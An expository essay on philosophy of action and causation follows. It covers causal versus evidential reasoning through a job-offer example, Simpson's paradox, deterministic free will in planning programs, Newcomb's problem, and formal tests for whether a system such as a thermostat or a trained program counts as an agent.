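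An act is evidence about its causes, so if Ada accepts, her friend learns something about what she wanted. In a short verse, Pearl advises deliberators never to use the evidence an act would give about its motives when deciding whether to choose it. Pearl (2013) explains in *Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects* that his notation for an action, *do*(*x*), stands for setting a variable *X* to a fixed value *x* and asking how this affects the probabilities of other variables.

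### Two success rates for one job

Suppose half of all candidates for jobs like Ada's are adaptable, meaning that they settle quickly in a new place. Nobody measures this trait. Of the adaptable candidates, 90% accept the job, compared with 10% of the others. Among those who accept, adaptable candidates have an 80% chance of succeeding and the others have a 40% chance. Out of 1,000 candidates, we would expect these numbers.

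| | Candidates | Accept | Accept and succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptable | 500 | 450 | 360 |
| Not adaptable | 500 | 50 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 380 |

If an observer knows only that Ada was a candidate and that she accepted, his credence that she will succeed should be 380/500, or 0.76. Her acceptance raises his credence that she is adaptable from 0.5 to 450/500, or 0.9, so

P(success | accept) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76.

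The economist now sets her decision to "accept". This removes the influence of adaptability on acceptance but leaves its influence on success. Her acceptance therefore tells him nothing about whether she is adaptable, and that probability stays at 0.5:

P(success | *do*(accept)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60.

Both figures are correct. The first is the success rate among people who choose such jobs. A landlord who lets flats only to people who have accepted would want this figure. The second is what the success rate would be if candidates' character had no influence on whether they took the job. If an employer could make all 1,000 candidates move, about 600 would succeed.

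Ada can't use either figure to decide until she knows what would happen if she stayed. *Why did they do that* makes a similar point about a question Pearl uses, "I am about to quit my job, but should I?" The paper agrees that causal reasoning helps to answer it, but holds that the person's alternatives and preferences are equally important. Suppose Ada cares only about succeeding, and her chance of success if she stays is 0.7, whether or not she is adaptable. She should then accept if 0.76 is the right figure for her and decline if 0.60 is.

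If all she knows about herself is that she is a candidate, she should use 0.60. Accepting the job would be evidence that she is adaptable, but it wouldn't make her adaptable.

Ada probably knows more than that. If she knows that she is adaptable, both calculations give 0.8, because accepting provides no further evidence about the trait. Or she might notice at four o'clock that she feels strongly drawn to the job. If this feeling is as good a sign of adaptability as acceptance is, her credence that she is adaptable should already be 0.9. The intervention figure then rises to 0.76 as well, and she should accept. This doesn't break Pearl's rule, because the evidence comes from a feeling she has whichever answer she gives.

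### The same numbers with different causes

Even with complete statistics, a modeller may not be able to tell which figure to use. Pearl's example is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship between two variables reverses when we divide people into groups. Eighty patients have the same illness, and half take a drug.

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
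| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Patients who took the drug recovered less often among both men and women, but more often overall. Men recover more often than women with or without the drug, and most of the people who took it were men. If a doctor gave it to everyone, half of the patients would still be women, so the recovery rate would be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. If she gave it to nobody, the rate would be 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5, so she should withhold it.

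Suppose the numbers stay the same, but the two groups differ in blood pressure instead of sex, and the drug changes blood pressure. Of the 40 people who take the drug, 30 end up in the group that recovers more often, compared with 10 of the 40 who don't take it. Moving people between the groups is now part of what the drug does, so the doctor should compare the overall recovery rates, 50% with the drug and 40% without, and prescribe it. Pearl concludes that no statistical test could show the doctor which rows to use, because the statistics are the same in both cases.

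A modeller's advice therefore depends on what he thinks causes the choice and what he thinks the choice causes. A prediction often requires fewer causal assumptions. Ismael, in *Freedom, Compulsion, and Causation*, points out that preventing bad breath is not an effective way to prevent cancer, because bad breath doesn't cause cancer. Bad breath could still help a doctor predict who has the disease.

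The modeller also has to decide which variables are actions, which textbooks on decision theory and artificial intelligence usually take as given. *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (2014) asks how to tell actions from other variables, and proposes that a variable is an action if we can think of it as the result of an intervention. On this proposal, Ada's acceptance can be an act in one of the economist's calculations and an action in the next.

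### Does causation depend on the deliberator?

In "General Propositions and Causality" (1929), Frank Ramsey suggested that the general difference between cause and effect arises from the situation of someone deliberating. He observed that what a person does now can be a sign of the past to other people, or to herself later, but that for her at the time it affects only the probability of the future. This fits the job calculation, where Ada's friend can treat her acceptance as a sign of adaptability, but Ada should not while she is choosing. Ramsey's observation doesn't require that deliberation crowds out prediction, because Ada could predict her answer without treating it as a sign of anything.

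In the version of this idea that Huw Price and Peter Menzies defended in 1993, one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. The basic laws of physics work almost equally well in both directions of time, but the view could explain why we think causes come before their effects, because people remember the past and deliberate about options ahead of them. *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (2020) quotes Price's suggestion that perhaps "future" here should mean what lies ahead of the deliberator in this way. *A Deliberative Account of Causation* (Fernandes 2016) also explains the direction of causation by the evidence that deliberating agents have.

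The main objection is that lightning started forest fires before anyone deliberated. Menzies and Price reply by comparing causation to colour. We may have to explain what "red" means by how things look to people, but berries were red before there were people to see them. Likewise, lightning caused fires in empty forests because an agent who could have produced the lightning would have had a way to start a fire. Menzies and Price appeal to similar events on a smaller scale to account for events that nobody could control, such as earthquakes.

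This is a good answer to the objection that the view implies there was no causation before people. Another worry is that "bringing about" already means causing, so the definition is circular. Menzies and Price answer that, before having any general idea of causation, everyone learns from experience what it is like to do one thing to achieve another. *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* describes an even simpler learner, a machine that sets its own actuators at random and mechanically finds out how its sensors respond. But the machine can learn this only because its surroundings already respond in regular ways.

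Those regularities might be enough to explain causation. *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* (Papineau, 2025) explains it by laws whose inputs vary independently of each other. For example, whether lightning strikes might be independent of whether the wood is dry, while a fire depends on both. This pattern would hold even if nobody had ever wanted to start a fire.

Ramsey and Price explain well why people care about interventions, but an intervention's effects don't seem to depend on anyone's point of view. If an employer made all 1,000 candidates move, about 600 would succeed, whether a candidate, a friend or an economist counted them.

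### A program that must consider routes it will not take

Suppose Ada wants to drive to the new city to look at flats, and asks a route planner for the fastest way. The program is deterministic and works in three steps:

1. List the available routes.
2. Calculate how long the journey would take on each one.
3. Return the route with the shortest time.

The route planner calculates 50 minutes for the motorway, 58 for the road through town and 65 for the coast road, and returns the motorway. With the same map and traffic data, it would always return the motorway. But it has to calculate all three times before it can pick the shortest.

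The computer scientist John McCarthy, one of the founders of research on artificial intelligence, thought that this was the simplest kind of free will. McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, divides a decision into two stages. The first works out the possible actions and their consequences, and the second selects the action whose consequences the agent prefers. He writes *Result*(*a*, *s*) for the situation that would follow if the agent did *a* in situation *s*. With two possible actions, the rule is

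*Choose*(*a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) = *a*₁ if the agent prefers *Result*(*a*₁, *s*) to *Result*(*a*₂, *s*), and *a*₂ otherwise.

Under a further formula, the agent does whatever *Choose* selects. In McCarthy's example, greedy John always prefers more money, and he would have $2 million after one action and $1 million after the other. The theory of *Result* leaves both futures open because it gives the consequences of each action but not which action John will take. Adding the rule for choosing leaves only one future. So a deterministic process can use a theory that leaves several futures open. McCarthy thinks people feel free because they can observe the first stage in themselves.

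He adds that the situations in the first stage are approximations, not full states of the world. They resemble List's agential states in this respect, but the comparison gives List only limited support because List's forks are in the agent's own history, whereas the planner's forks are in its description of possible journeys.

McCarthy's test concerns how a system reaches its decisions, not only what it does. A noughts-and-crosses program that compares the possible moves has this simple free will, but a program that makes the same moves by looking up each position in a table does not. To find out whether apes compare consequences, McCarthy proposed an experiment in which an ape uses a lever to send a prize left or right through six adjustable baffles. The baffles have 64 settings, too many for a simple rule. If an ape trained on 32 of them could manage the other 32 without further trial and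 error, it would be reasonable to conclude that the ape was predicting where the prize would go.

Gary Drescher (2009), in *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, explains why the rejected options matter. He imagines a deterministic virtual world where an agent stands between some fruit and a cliff. The agent goes toward the fruit because it has worked out that it would fall if it went the other way. Drescher argues that this is a real choice even though the program had already fixed the outcome, just as a computer really adds up a list of numbers even though the total was fixed before it started. An agent that did nothing because the future was fixed would get less fruit.

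In *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, uses planning programs to explain why determinism seems to conflict with the experience of choosing. Many of these programs keep a list of states labelled "reachable". They must include their own basic actions from the start, and then add whatever those actions would lead to. For example, if you can throw a rock, and a thrown rock would break the window, you can break the window. Yudkowsky thinks that human brains do something similar, and that "I could" is how the label "reachable" feels from inside. When people hear that only one future is physically possible, they conclude that every action except one should lose its label.

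### Does the planner vindicate the options or explain them away?

Yudkowsky's own words suggest both answers. He writes that possibility is "in the mind", which seems to put Ada's options in the same category as optical illusions. But when a commenter called deliberation illusory, he replied that explaining something is not explaining it away. Another commenter objected that this kind of possibility is just ignorance. Someone who knew no astronomy might claim that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit at any time. After learning some, he could still insist that Mars could be anywhere if it wanted to be, but that would only mean that Mars could be elsewhere if it were different.

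The objection fails because the planner compares routes, whereas Mars doesn't move by comparing places it might go. What the planner calculates about the rejected routes can be true. If Ada took the coast road, the journey would take about 65 minutes. The calculation can also be wrong. If a bridge on the coast road collapsed last night and the map is out of date, the planner will list a route that nobody can drive. We can therefore distinguish real options from mistaken ones, which we couldn't do if they were all illusions.

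However, a planner can also list a road that is open to traffic but that the planner cannot select. Suppose a programming error makes step 3 discard any route with "coast" in its name. The program still calculates the time for the coast road, but it would not return that road even if it were the fastest. The obstacle is in the part that selects, as it is for Danielle with the blond puppy. An option is real in the sense that matters to planning only if the system can select it when the reasons favour it. The working planner meets this condition for all three routes, because it would have returned the coast road if an accident had blocked the other two.

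The planner therefore justifies treating the options as things to compare, but not as futures that could all follow from the same complete state. Yudkowsky accepts this. In *Possibility and Could-ness*, he holds that "I could jump off the cliff" can be true from my point of view even if it is physically impossible that I will jump. The key phrase is "if I wanted", which makes his view a conditional account of ability. He also suggests that "could" is always relative to the agent, which sounds closer to the claim that possibility depends on context. Knowles warns that people often confuse these two ideas. Only the conditional account needs an explanation of how Danielle could want the puppy.

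Pearl calls free will a "software illusion" and asks what makes it useful. In the planner, the useful part does not seem to be an illusion. Believing that nothing caused the selection would be an illusion, but step 2 doesn't require that belief. An incompatibilist can accept all this and still say that the planner isn't free, because a programmer decided that it should prefer speed. This objection rests on the familiar demand for an *ultimate* source, which Yudkowsky describes in his next post, *The Ultimate Source*. McCarthy doesn't try to meet that demand in his theory, and he leaves praise and blame for a more complicated one.

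### Newcomb's problem

In the job example, Ada should follow the intervention figure. A puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb makes the same advice much harder to accept. Ada faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Yesterday a predictor put the million in the opaque box if and only if he predicted that she would take that box alone. His predictions are right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. Nobody can change the contents now.

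| | The million is there | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory tells her to evaluate each choice by what she should expect on learning that she had made it:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

The outside model recommends taking one box, because its expected value is $979,000 higher than that of taking both. One box would still have the higher expected value if the predictor were much less accurate, as long as his accuracy was above 50.05%.

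Causal decision theory tells her to evaluate each choice by what it would bring about. Let *q* be her credence that the million is already there. Setting her choice by intervention doesn't change *q*, so the values are:

- One box: *q* × $1,000,000.
- Both boxes: *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

It recommends taking both boxes, which has an advantage of exactly $1,000 whatever *q* is. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of ten essays on the puzzle, reports a split of about 40% one-boxers to 60% two-boxers.

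The theories use the same model but treat Ada's choice differently. In the model, something about her yesterday, perhaps her character, influenced both the prediction and today's choice. The evidential calculation leaves her choice connected to that earlier cause, so she learns about the box from what she does, as a spectator would. The causal calculation removes the connection and treats her choice as set from outside. Neither calculation requires determinism to be false. *Critical Notice*, a review of work by the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel, quotes his description of someone who is nearly sure that her act has been predicted but won't be sure *which* act until she does it. By Pereboom's standard she can deliberate, and Sobel argues that she should take both boxes.

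We can't tell from the 99% figure how the predictor works. Suppose he relies on a gene that makes people like taking one box. The case then has the same structure as the job example, with the gene in place of adaptability. Taking one box would be good news about Ada's genes but wouldn't put any money in the box, so she should take both.

Drescher's predictor instead takes a detailed snapshot of the world and simulates what she will do. Her reasoning then seems to matter to the prediction in a way it doesn't when the predictor tests for a gene. Drescher defends taking one box with an example about raising his hand. A state of the universe has property *P* if the laws of physics imply that his right hand will be up a billion years later. In a deterministic world, he can raise his hand now and be sure that the universe had *P* a billion years ago. Raising it doesn't change the past or cause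 anything in it, but he thinks he has as much choice about *P* as about his hand.

Drescher keeps the laws of nature fixed and lets the past vary with the act, which conflicts with the consequence argument's premise that nobody has any choice about the distant past. Lewis instead kept the distant past fixed and allowed a small miracle. In Newcomb's problem, Drescher holds that if Ada took only one box, the earlier state of the world would have led the predictor to put the million in that box.

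Drescher needs a way to tell this case from the job example, or he will have to say that Ada has a choice about whether she is adaptable. One way is to intervene on her reasoning rather than on the act. If the predictor ran an exact copy of her reasoning, changing the outcome of that reasoning would change both the prediction and her choice. On this model, she should take one box, although the model still uses an intervention. Drescher admits that he has no precise theory of what would be the case if she acted differently, but he sketches computational models of this kind of reasoning in *Good and Real*.

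Drescher applies the same idea to a game without a predictor. Two players each write "cooperate" or "defect". They get $99 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $100 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player writes, defecting pays $1 more. But if both players are certain to find the correct answer to the same problem, they will write the same word, so Drescher thinks they should cooperate and get $99 each. He leaves open how far this applies to people who reason less perfectly.

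Causal decision theory has difficult cases too. In Andy Egan's example, a man can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, is fairly sure that he isn't one, and believes that only a psychopath would press the button. Given his present credences, causal decision theory recommends pressing, but if he presses, he should expect to die. Pruss (2010), in *Causal decision theory and determinism*, concludes that neither theory's method always works. He keeps their underlying ideal of choosing *A* over *B* if and only if *A* would be better given the facts that the choice doesn't affect. A causal theorist can reply that as the man becomes inclined to press, he should become more confident that he is a psychopath and reconsider. This reply treats his inclination as evidence, as Ada treated hers when she felt drawn to the job.

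The case for taking one box is strongest when someone is deciding what sort of agent to be, or to build. An engineer who knew that the predictor would examine her program tomorrow should write it to take one box, because that will cause the predictor to put the million in the box. Causal decision theory gives the same advice, since the prediction hasn't happened yet. It recommends taking both boxes only when the choice comes after the predictor has filled the box or left it empty.

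Drescher tests this disagreement by making both boxes transparent. The predictor now puts in the million only if his simulation shows that Ada would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the million. She sees $1,001,000. Drescher says she should still take only the million, and points out that people who would take both never see the million. That is a good reason to have become someone who leaves the $1,000, but it is much harder to see how leaving it now could get her anything she doesn't already have.

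## Is being an agent relative to who is describing the system?

McCarthy attributed a simple kind of free will to programs that compare their possible actions, and Ada's route planner is one. But an electrical engineer could describe the planner as voltages changing in a chip, without mentioning options, goals or choices. If both descriptions are accurate, the planner may really be an agent, or people may just find it convenient to talk as if it were one.

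### Dennett's three stances

Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's make-up. In the design stance, we assume it will do what its designers built it to do. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it will do given its beliefs and desires.

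Suppose the thermostat in Ada's flat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17. Someone using the physical stance calculates how far a metal strip bends at that temperature and whether it closes a circuit. Someone using the design stance reads in the manual that the heating comes on when the room is colder than the setting. Someone using the intentional stance thinks the thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees, believes it is colder than that, and will therefore turn on the heating. All three predict that the heating will come on. According to *Dennett's Ark* in the London Review of Books, Dennett sometimes applies the intentional stance even to a thermostat, and holds that we use it because it works.

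Describing people as agents often lets us predict what they will do when no other method would. If you throw a brick at someone, you can predict that she will duck because she can see it and doesn't want it to hit her. Nobody could make that prediction by following the light from the brick to her eyes and then every signal from her eyes to her muscles.

### What a describer can miss

This might show only that beliefs and desires are a useful shortcut. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) argues that they are more than that, starting with a much simpler kind of pattern. A printer produces ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but "ten black, ten white, and so on" is much shorter. If a few dots are the wrong colour, we can list the exceptions and still save space. If nearly half are wrong, the list is so long that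 we save nothing.

Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every dot, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". People with different eyes or interests may notice different patterns, but a pattern doesn't begin to exist when someone notices it.

He then applies this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell will be on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are, and will otherwise be off. This world is deterministic, so anyone patient enough can predict it perfectly. Mathematicians have proved that a configuration of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, so a very large one could play chess against itself.

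An observer who knows this can predict what comes next by working out white's best move, instead of calculating the states of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. The quick prediction is riskier, because the program may play badly or stray cells may damage the computer. An observer who only calculates cells would make no mistakes about them, but if he were shown two different configurations that represent the same chess position, he would have no reason to expect the same move from both until he had finished both calculations. Even then, he would not know why they led to the same result.

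### Is the pattern only in the eye of the beholder?

Dennett attributes to the philosopher Richard Rorty the view that the pattern people see when they explain each other by beliefs and desires exists only in the minds of those who see it. On this view, their explanations seem to succeed because they all share the same practice and encourage each other. Astrologers likewise have a detailed system and see its patterns everywhere.

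Dennett replies that nobody has ever got rich by betting on astrological patterns, "but only by selling the patterns to others". Someone who uses people's beliefs and desires to bet on what they will do can expect to win. Similarly, a sailor off the coast of Maine does better with a nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas, because the chart shows where the rocks are.

The reply is convincing, and it also avoids a regress. If Ada were an agent only because someone described her as one, her describer would need a describer too, and so on. On Dennett's view, the pattern in her behaviour exists even if no one else is there to describe it.

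However, Dennett allows observers more choice than this reply suggests. He imagines that Brown and Jones each have a detailed theory of what Ella believes and wants. Both make money betting on what she will do, and each treats his wrong predictions as noise. They may even disagree about whether she will kill herself. Dennett thinks both patterns could be equally real, with no deeper fact to settle which theory describes her actual beliefs. This makes some of Ella's beliefs indeterminate, but it doesn't let observers choose whether she is an agent, because both theories treat her as one.

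Millhouse (2021) thinks that Dennett's paper leaves it unclear how real these patterns are supposed to be, and proposes a stricter test based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program should be able to interpret it that way. This excludes interpretations that supply the pattern themselves, such as a dictionary long enough to translate the vibrations of atoms in a stone into a game of chess.

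### Comparing agents with devices

Researchers at the AI company DeepMind have turned parts of Dennett's idea into calculations. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two hypotheses about a system from its behaviour alone. If it is a device, a rule connects its inputs directly to its outputs. If it is an agent, it has a goal and chooses outputs that serve the goal. They give each hypothesis a probability of one half at the start and apply Bayes' rule, so that

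P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

They tested this with a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends on its last move and what is directly in front of it. An agent heads for a balloon by the shortest route, with occasional mistakes. The scores below measure how badly each hypothesis predicted the triangle's path, so lower scores are better.

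| The triangle's path | Device score | Agent score | Better hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |
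| Heads for one balloon, then another, if agents may change goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| The same path, if agents must keep one goal | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |

Each score is the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability under that hypothesis. In the second row, the agent hypothesis is better by 6.85, so the path is about *e*^6.85, or 940, times as probable under it. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore 940/941, or 99.9%.

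The random path shows a weakness of the method. Neither hypothesis predicts it well, but the triangle still gets a 92% probability of being a device because the calculation considers only those two hypotheses. The verdict also depends on the observer's assumptions. In the last two rows, the triangle follows the same path, but the verdict reverses when the observer stops allowing agents to change their minds.

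Orseau and colleagues call a thermostat a "knife edge" case. It can be described as a device ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") or as an agent ("keep the temperature close to the setting"), and the two descriptions are about equally simple, so neither has a clear advantage. One part of the go-playing program AlphaGo can choose strong moves without searching ahead, and it is much simpler to describe as an agent. "It wants to win" is very short, whereas describing it as a device would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

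This advantage depends partly on the observer's computing power. A sufficiently general list of possible devices includes programs that plan, so any agent can also be described as a device if the description includes a planning program. For an observer with unlimited time, the agent description could save only the fixed length of that program. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising computing time, which any real observer has to take into account.

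### What if the heater worked the other way round?

A rock may block a pipe only because it happens to be exactly the right size. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Orseau's method could mistake the rock for an agent because the method considers only what a system actually does. They propose that agents are systems that would change their policy, or rule for acting, if their actions affected the world differently. A firm, for example, would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock is not an agent under this definition because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

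Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. Now suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips with probability 0.75. Choosing right gives it a chance of only 0.30, and choosing left gives it 0.70. A mouse that has learned about the change through repeated trials should start choosing left, and if it does, it passes the test.

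The experimenters can also find out what the mouse wants. If they make its position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese, it will stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues imagine changing the thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would still switch the heater on when the room was cold, and the room would get colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt to the change, so it isn't an agent. If the firm warned Ada that its website had swapped the buttons for accepting and declining, she would adapt by pressing the other one.

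But if the thermostat's designers had known about the change to the heater, they would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. They say the same about most programs that learn from rewards (reinforcement learning). The program's policy is fixed after training, so the training process is an agent but the finished program usually isn't.

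The wider verdict is true but not very informative about the thermostat. A doorstop together with its manufacturer would pass too, since the manufacturer would have made a different doorstop if doors worked differently. The wider verdict is more informative about a trained program, because training can give the program a complicated goal that nobody wrote down.

What counts as a change of policy can also be unclear. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, use a version of the same test but make agency a matter of degree. They exclude thermostats, but they count a language model as adapting when it responds differently because of something earlier in the conversation, even though its internal settings stay the same. Suppose someone tells a language model that two commands have been swapped, and it then uses the right one. We could say that it changed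 its policy, or that it followed a fixed policy for responding to messages.

### Choosing a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, think this kind of problem affects every test for agency. They start from a definition with four conditions, which requires an agent to have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal and adapt its behaviour to that goal. They argue that we can't apply any of these conditions without making a choice first:

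- **The boundary.** When a person uses a stick, we can count the stick as part of her or as part of her surroundings.
- **The source of action.** Whether a causal model contains an agent depends on which variables the modeller includes, as Kenton and colleagues themselves say.
- **The goal.** Every system acts as if it had some goal. A rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, so we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
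- **Adaptation.** We may count any change in what a system does, or only a change in the rule it follows.

Together these choices make up a reference frame. Suppose we draw the boundary around the thermostat's case, count a goal as meaningful if it helps us predict the thermostat, and count any response to temperature as adaptation. The thermostat is then an agent. If we instead require adaptation to change the thermostat's rule, it isn't an agent. If we then extend the boundary to include its designers, the larger system is an agent. Even a broken thermostat that always sends the signal for 20 degrees can have a goal, if we accept "set the temperature to 20 degrees" as meaningful.

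Abel and colleagues call such choices arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof of their claim to later work. They also mention Dennett's suggestion that we prefer frames that help us predict or explain. That would rule out the rock's supposed goal, because attributing to it the goal of looking like a rock doesn't help us predict anything. It would not settle the thermostat's case, where the agent and device descriptions are about equally useful.

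### Agency as a fact about what is inside

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that if agency depended on a frame of reference, it would be a property of perspectives rather than of systems. They also distrust tests based on behaviour, because systems that behave alike can work very differently inside. McCarthy had a similar reason for distinguishing a program that compares moves from one that looks up the same moves in a table.

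They divide systems into three classes according to how they process information. A Class I system responds to its present input and has no memory. In Class II, past inputs also affect the response, but the rule for combining them never changes. In Class III, the system's own activity changes the rule. If *I*ₜ is the input at time *t*, *R*ₜ the response and *T*ₜ the rule, then apart from random noise,

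*R*ₜ = *T*ₜ(*I*ₜ) and *T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ),

where *G* determines how each response alters the rule. Kagan and colleagues claim that only Class III systems can be agents. They don't claim that all of them are, so their test can show that something lacks agency but can't show that anything has it.

They put ordinary on/off thermostats in Class I, but they list "Bang Bang" thermostats, which switch heating fully on or off, as Class II feedback systems. The difference may be whether the describer includes the feedback loop, in which case she is choosing a boundary after all. Their simulated thermostat switches between two settings on a timer regardless of the input, so it leaves out a thermostat's main function, which is to respond to temperature. Thermostats in either class still don't count as agents, because agents must be in Class III.

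The line between Class II and Class III has a similar problem. The Class II example is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current previously applied to it. The Class III example adds variables that slowly adjust how strongly the component responds. But *G* never changes in the equation above, so we could treat *T*ₜ as part of the system's memory and say that the whole system follows one fixed rule, as a Class II system does.

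Kagan and colleagues can answer that the two components behave differently in the laboratory. When they simulated both with a repeating input, the ordinary memristor's graph of output against input retraced the same loop, while the adaptive one's loop gradually shifted. That difference is objective, but the decision to call one variable "memory" and another "the rule" depends on the describer.

The University of Michigan working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) also starts from what is inside a system, but its standard is more flexible. It defines an agent as a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of agency, and lists seven relevant capacities: representing its surroundings and options, having goals, assigning expected values to options, selecting and starting actions, planning and monitoring itself, learning from results, and doing all this without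 outside control. A system can have each capacity to a greater or lesser degree.

A motion-sensitive light switch has only the most basic form of agency, because it starts one of a fixed set of responses to a stimulus. The same seems true of a thermostat. Chai and Railton are willing to call a sponge larva an agent, since it can swim towards light, dodge threats and find somewhere to settle on a reef. They say the same of a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room and checks the floor for dust. Grains of sand in a current are not agents, even if they follow the same path as the larva.

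This is more informative than a single yes or no because it describes what a system can do and explains why people hesitate over larvae and vacuum cleaners. But we still have to decide how much of each capacity something needs to count as an agent. Chai and Railton accept this, since they say definitions of agency vary with people's purposes, and they don't look for a canonical one.

### Does depending on a frame make a verdict arbitrary?

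A passenger on a train can be motionless relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Both speeds are matters of fact, and someone who says she is moving at 30 kilometres an hour relative to the track is wrong. A property can therefore depend on a frame and still be objective, so Kagan and colleagues' objection to frame-dependence needs further argument.

Many reinforcement learning programs have two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each action would bring, and the actor takes the action that the critic rates highest. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a detailed causal model of such a program contains two agents, because the actor tries to follow the critic's advice and the critic tries to predict accurately. A coarser model contains one agent that acts to get rewards. Both models are accurate, although they contain different numbers of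 agents.

A third model treats the critic as an agent and the actor as a mere mechanism. It implies that the system is trying only to make good predictions, not to influence its surroundings or its reward. Kenton and colleagues reject this model because the system as a whole plainly is trying to influence both. An engineer who relied on it might miss a danger. So we can choose between one agent and two, depending on how much detail we need, but we can't draw the diagram however we like.

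The comparison with speed is limited because nobody has a formula for converting one verdict about agency into another, as physicists do for speeds in different reference frames. Some of the choices that Abel and colleagues describe, such as what counts as a meaningful goal, are also more like deciding how high a hill must be to count as a mountain, which people can disagree about while agreeing on the hill's height.

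The same is true of the thermostat. It responds to temperature, it would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room, and its designers would have built it differently if they had expected that. These facts don't depend on who is describing it. Someone deciding whether to replace the thermostat along with the heater needs to know that it would not adapt, and can reasonably say that it isn't an agent. Someone who just wants to know when the heating will come on can say that it wants the room to be warmer. These two people disagree only about how to describe the thermostat.

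Ada's agency doesn't depend on such choices. Her beliefs and desires help others predict her, she would change what she does if her actions had different effects, and she has all seven capacities on Chai and Railton's list. Someone could still invent a frame in which she isn't an agent, for example by counting only actions with no outside influence as hers, but that frame would be bad for almost any purpose.

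### Intended effects and side effects

Knowing that something is an agent doesn't tell us which of its effects it intends. Suppose the route planner sends Ada along the motorway, which gets her to the new city in 50 minutes and adds to the noise in a village beside the road. The planner selected the motorway for the journey time, and the noise seems to be only a side effect.

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give a test that separates the two. Roughly, we imagine that an effect would happen whatever the agent did, and ask whether some other action would then be at least as good for the agent. If so, the agent was acting to bring about that effect. They also require the set of effects we hold fixed to contain nothing unnecessary, so we can't count the noise as intended just by including it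 with the journey time.

The planner cares only about time, and the next fastest route, through town, takes 58 minutes.

| Effect we guarantee on every route | Time by motorway | Time through town | Does the motorway keep its advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival in 50 minutes | 50 minutes | 50 minutes | No, so the effect is intended |
| Noise in the village | 50 minutes | 58 minutes | Yes, so the effect is not intended |

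In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues (2024) develop a related definition within causal models and use it to infer the intentions of trained programs and language models from their behaviour. Kenton and colleagues' test for agency can serve a similar purpose. The planner would change its route if the motorway became slow, but not if it became quiet.

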